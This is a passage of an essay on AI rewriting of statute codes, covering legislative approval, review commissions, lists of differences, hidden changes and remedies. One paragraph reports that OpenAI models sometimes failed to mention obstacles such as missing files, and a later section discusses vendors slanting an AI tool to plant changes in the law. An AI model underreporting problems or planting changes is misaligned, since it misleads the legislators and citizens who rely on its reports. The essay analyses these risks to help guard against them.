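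The reply works for validity, but a vote may show less about what legislators intend than it seems to. Rabanos and Spaić discuss the philosopher Francesca Poggi, who distinguishes approving a text from approving a text with a particular meaning. Poggi thinks legislators share only the intention to approve the text, since they agree to follow a procedure and accept whatever it produces as law. Members who vote for a nonsubstantive rewrite also approve a promise that the new words mean what the old ones did. In *Fleming*, the words and the promise conflicted, and the court enforced the words.

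When a package is too long to read, like San Francisco's 362-page ordinance, legislators can still intend to enact it and trust the drafter, as they do with long bills from their own staff. That trust is reasonable if the drafter understood both the original and the rewrite, can answer questions about any sentence, and will suffer professionally for a bad mistake. A model can also generate answers, but its explanations may not reflect how it produced the wording, and it has no career to lose. A person whose career is at stake therefore has to take responsibility for the draft.

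Even a legislature's vote to enact the rewrite settles only what the law is. Whether the old and new texts give the same results is a question of fact, and a unanimous legislature can get it wrong, as Congress did with the Revised Statutes in 1874.

### Sludge Units

Ho and colleagues want Congress to assign permanent expert commissions, which they call Sludge Units, to tidy its code. They model these on the commission that chose which American military bases to close. Closing a base hurt one district badly but saved each taxpayer only a little, so members of Congress bargained to protect one another's bases. Congress got around this by having an independent commission draw up a single list, then voting yes or no on the whole list without amendments. Members had to weigh the total benefit against the total loss, and could tell angry voters that the commission had chosen the bases.

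A Sludge Unit would review assigned titles of the US Code on a regular cycle. Its lawyers and technical staff would look for provisions that are obsolete or no longer serve their purpose. They would send Congress packages of repeals and consolidations for a fast vote, again without amendments.

The best argument for this is that legislators get credit for new laws and almost none for maintenance, so they might not act on even a perfect list of dead provisions. They also have a poor record of reviewing provisions one at a time. San Francisco's supervisors have a rule that most commissions and advisory bodies should have an expiry date, which would force a periodic review, but a civil grand jury found in 2024 that more than three quarters of the city's advisory bodies had no expiry date.

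Ho and colleagues think their commission would have an easier job than the base-closure commission. Closing a base means weighing local jobs against national needs, whereas few people will defend an annual report on a programme that no longer exists. But the lack of opposition also weakens the case for banning amendments. The Senate passes uncontroversial restatements by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and a package that changes nothing should usually pass this way. The ban matters most when somebody stands to lose from the package, in which case the package probably isn't neutral.

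The proposal's defenders could fairly answer that a member may protect a dead provision as a bargaining chip, and that restatements often wait years for a vote. But legislators have reason to insist on neutrality. In 2014 Representative James Sensenbrenner, who wanted to revise the federal criminal code, warned that the effort would "go down in flames" unless it stayed neutral on policy.

A ban on amendments would also stop Congress from correcting drafting errors. If someone found a wrong "and" in a 900-page package, members would have to enact the error or reject the whole package. One compromise would be to let a small group of members, say 20, remove any item and send it through the ordinary procedure. Undisputed items would still move quickly, and the number removed would give a rough idea of how neutral the package was.

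Such a vote suits the repeal of obsolete provisions better than it suits an AI rewrite. When Congress repeals a reporting duty, members can see what they are giving up. A reworded section stays in force, and a mistake in it may go unnoticed for years.

### What the approvers need to see

Few members can compare 10,000 pages with the old law, but most can judge a clear list of differences. The list should give the source of each provision, the reading that the drafter chose if there was more than one, and every known case that would come out differently. If Congress replaced the rules on house sales with a text based on the Catala code, one entry might look like this:

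| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | Section 121(a) of the tax code and Treasury regulation 1.121-1(c)(1) |
| Reading chosen | "Two years" means 730 days |
| Known difference | The regulation also accepts 24 full months. A seller with 24 full months but only 727 days would lose the exclusion |
| Who gains and who loses | The Treasury gains, and a few sellers lose |
| How people looked for differences | A tax lawyer compared both texts and tested cases close to the limit |

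A committee that saw this entry would probably restore the 24 months in a few minutes. The last line matters because "no known difference" means little if nobody looked for one. The entries with the most money or people at stake should come first, or members will face another document too long to read.

A named lawyer should also sign each section to confirm that they have compared it with the old law. If a lawyer can compare 20 pages a day, a 10,000-page code takes 500 working days, or ten weeks for a team of ten. Lawyers will miss some errors, but a legislature should not enact sections that no responsible person has checked just because the AI rewrite is long.

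The model that wrote the new text could list the changes in minutes. That list would be a useful first draft, but it can include only the differences the model detected, and models don't always report problems they run into. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests, the new models failed more often than their predecessor to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. It also reports that the models did about as well as their predecessor on most other alignment tests, and that added instructions in OpenAI's coding tool greatly reduced the omissions.

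Missing files are common in law. Ho and colleagues cite an estimate that about 70 per cent of the 335,000 requirements in Virginia's administrative code are in outside documents that the code only refers to, such as technical standards. Michelle Daley, president of the Commonwealth Association of Legislative Counsel, points out in Jamaica Gleaner's *Drafting law in the age of AI* (2026) that many Caribbean laws are not readily available online, so an AI tool has to rely on news stories about them. A model that rewrites a safety rule without the standard behind it could produce a fluent new section and list no changes.

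A second list, which reviewers make without seeing the first, would help to show how much the model missed. Suppose the model lists 80 differences, the reviewers list 60, and 40 appear on both lists. The reviewers found 60 differences, of which the model had listed two thirds. If the model caught the same share of all differences, the total is about

80 × 60 ÷ 40 = 120.

The two lists together contain 100, so about 20 remain undiscovered. Ecologists estimate fish populations in the same way. The method assumes that the two searches are independent. If the model and the reviewers tend to overlook the same things, the true number is higher.

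### A change that someone meant to hide

A deliberate change is also easy to hide in a rewrite, because readers expect the wording to differ and have been promised that the law stays the same. If a company in Fleming's position had had a friend on the Texas drafting team, the friend would only have had to delete "directly to the state". Nothing suggests that this happened, but the text would have looked the same if it had.

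Spot checks offer little protection against a deliberately planted change. If a rewrite changes 20,000 sentences and reviewers check 500 at random, they have a 2.5 per cent chance (500 ÷ 20,000) of seeing one planted sentence. Random checks are good for estimating how common accidental errors are, but a person planting a change needs only one. Reviewers who see it may still miss it, because that person can choose wording that reads well and has a perfect entry in the derivation table.

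Ho and colleagues ask how a city or state that regulates AI companies could trust an AI vendor to have no ulterior motive. They don't report a case of a vendor planting a change, and human drafters and lobbyists have always had similar opportunities. But AI makes some of this tampering easier, because a vendor could slant the tool's instructions, and a drafter caught with a planted clause could blame the model.

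A government can make it harder to hide changes to the law in a rewrite by keeping the tool's instructions, the model's version and every draft, so that investigators can trace a suspicious sentence. It can also give each part of the code to reviewers with opposing interests. For example, landlords' lawyers and tenants' lawyers will each look for changes that favour the other side.

The legislature could also remove the reward for planting a change by providing that a change has no legal effect unless the official list declares it. Anyone who planted a change would then have to show it to the legislature or lose the benefit in court. This is a further argument for the vetoed Texas bills. The entries would have to include distinguishing cases, because a drafter could otherwise disguise the change in *Fleming* as "clarifies who may claim a refund", a true description that would leave members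 unaware that buyers could now claim from the state.

### Official rules on AI drafting

Existing rules mostly name a responsible person and require little evidence of what the AI did. In Britain, the minister Nick Thomas-Symonds said in a written answer of 19 May 2026 (*Cabinet Office*) that officials who draft legislation use AI most often to check and critique drafts. A "lead human drafter" remains responsible for each draft, and Parliament for scrutinising it.

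The House of Commons has its own staff to help members draft bills and amendments. They can use Microsoft's Copilot, but the House keeps no record of whether or when they do, according to Nick Smith's *Legislative Drafting* (2026), an answer given in April on behalf of the body that runs the House's administration. The member takes responsibility by presenting the bill or tabling the amendment. That is workable for a two-line amendment, which the member can read. With a long rewrite, the member would be responsible for text they couldn't have checked, and there would be no record to help anyone find out what went wrong.

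Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts the federal government's bills, is more cautious. Its May 2026 statement describes trials of AI for routine administration, internal messages and tasks such as searching and summarising internal work. The statement doesn't list drafting bills among the uses, and the office rules out using AI to replace human judgement, expertise or accountability.

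Drafters elsewhere in the Commonwealth have debated AI at several recent conferences. Many countries have too few drafters, which makes AI tools attractive. Daley told the Jamaica Gleaner that AI needs a "skilled artisan", someone who also understands the society the law is for, and that people must check its output very carefully. But the countries with the greatest shortage of drafters also have the fewest people to check that output.

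Maggy Krell, a member of California's State Assembly, planned to introduce a state constitutional amendment on 7 December 2026 that would bar AI from replacing human decisions in lawmaking and invalidate any law in which it had done so. Two thirds of each chamber and then the voters would have to approve the amendment. Legislators could still use AI for research and for compiling, comparing and summarising laws. Krell did not explain to NPR how anyone would establish that AI had replaced a human decision, and the law professor Ryan Calo warned that such a ban needs precise wording.

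Rewriting a code is a hard case for the proposal because it looks like compiling, which Krell would allow, but involves many small choices of meaning. If members approve 1,000 of those choices in bulk, a court could reasonably rule either way on whether humans made them. Anyone who lost money under the new code would have a reason to argue, perhaps years later, that humans didn't, and a ruling in their favour could cast doubt on every other section. Requiring a record of who chose each reading would achieve much of what Krell wants with less risk.

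Calo also worries that lawmakers who depend on AI may never learn to write laws. The same could happen to drafters, leaving nobody able to check the next rewrite. But Cary Coglianese, another law professor, told NPR that AI could reduce mistakes and human prejudice in lawmaking. A ban broad enough to stop careless use would probably also stop officials from using AI to find errors, which seems to be its most common use in British drafting.

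### Remedies after enactment

Some errors will get past any review, so a legislature should decide before it votes how people can have them corrected. It could set up a correction body like New Zealand's panel. It could add a savings clause, which keeps the old law in effect for some purpose, such as interpreting undeclared changes. Or it could keep both texts in force for a trial period.

| Remedy | Which text decides a dispute | Main weakness |
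|---|---|---|
| Correction body | The new one, until the legislature repairs it | Slow, and few people report errors that benefit them |
| Savings clause for undeclared changes | The old one | Careful readers need both texts for as long as the clause lasts |
| Trial period in which the old text prevails | The old one, until a fixed date | People have little reason to study the new text |
| Trial period in which people dealing with the state can choose | Whichever one the person picks | Costs the state money, and can't settle private disputes |

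A correction body lets people report errors without going to court, but it may struggle with a large rewrite. New Zealand's panel recommended about 140 corrections in ten years. A 10,000-page rewrite might contain 500 errors, which would take more than 35 years to work through at that pace. However, the panel's pace depended on how quickly people made submissions, and a larger body could work faster. The body should also be independent of whoever produced the rewrite, since a vendor or department that promised no changes will be reluctant to find any.

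A savings clause needs no staff and protects people from errors that nobody has found yet, but it works only if those people can get the old text. Ho and colleagues report that a California cabinet member asked for an open copy of the state's code from earlier years and was told it wasn't possible. A legislature that relies on a savings clause should publish the old code free of charge, with links from each new section to the one it replaced.

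If the old text still controls during a trial period, mistakes in the new one do little harm, but they are also harder to find. Taxpayers won't pay an adviser to study a text that can't yet affect their tax bill. Agencies would have to look for the mistakes by applying both texts to their real cases and publishing every difference.

Letting people choose between the old code and the new one would give them a reason to look for differences. A taxpayer would have to use the same code for a whole tax return. Every time someone did better under one text than the other, officials would learn of a case the two treat differently, including errors in taxpayers' favour that few people would have reported to a panel. The state would lose some revenue, which would also give officials a reason to fix mistakes quickly. This can't work between an employer and a worker or a landlord and a tenant, because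 each side would choose a different text. For those laws, the old text would have to prevail until the trial period ended.
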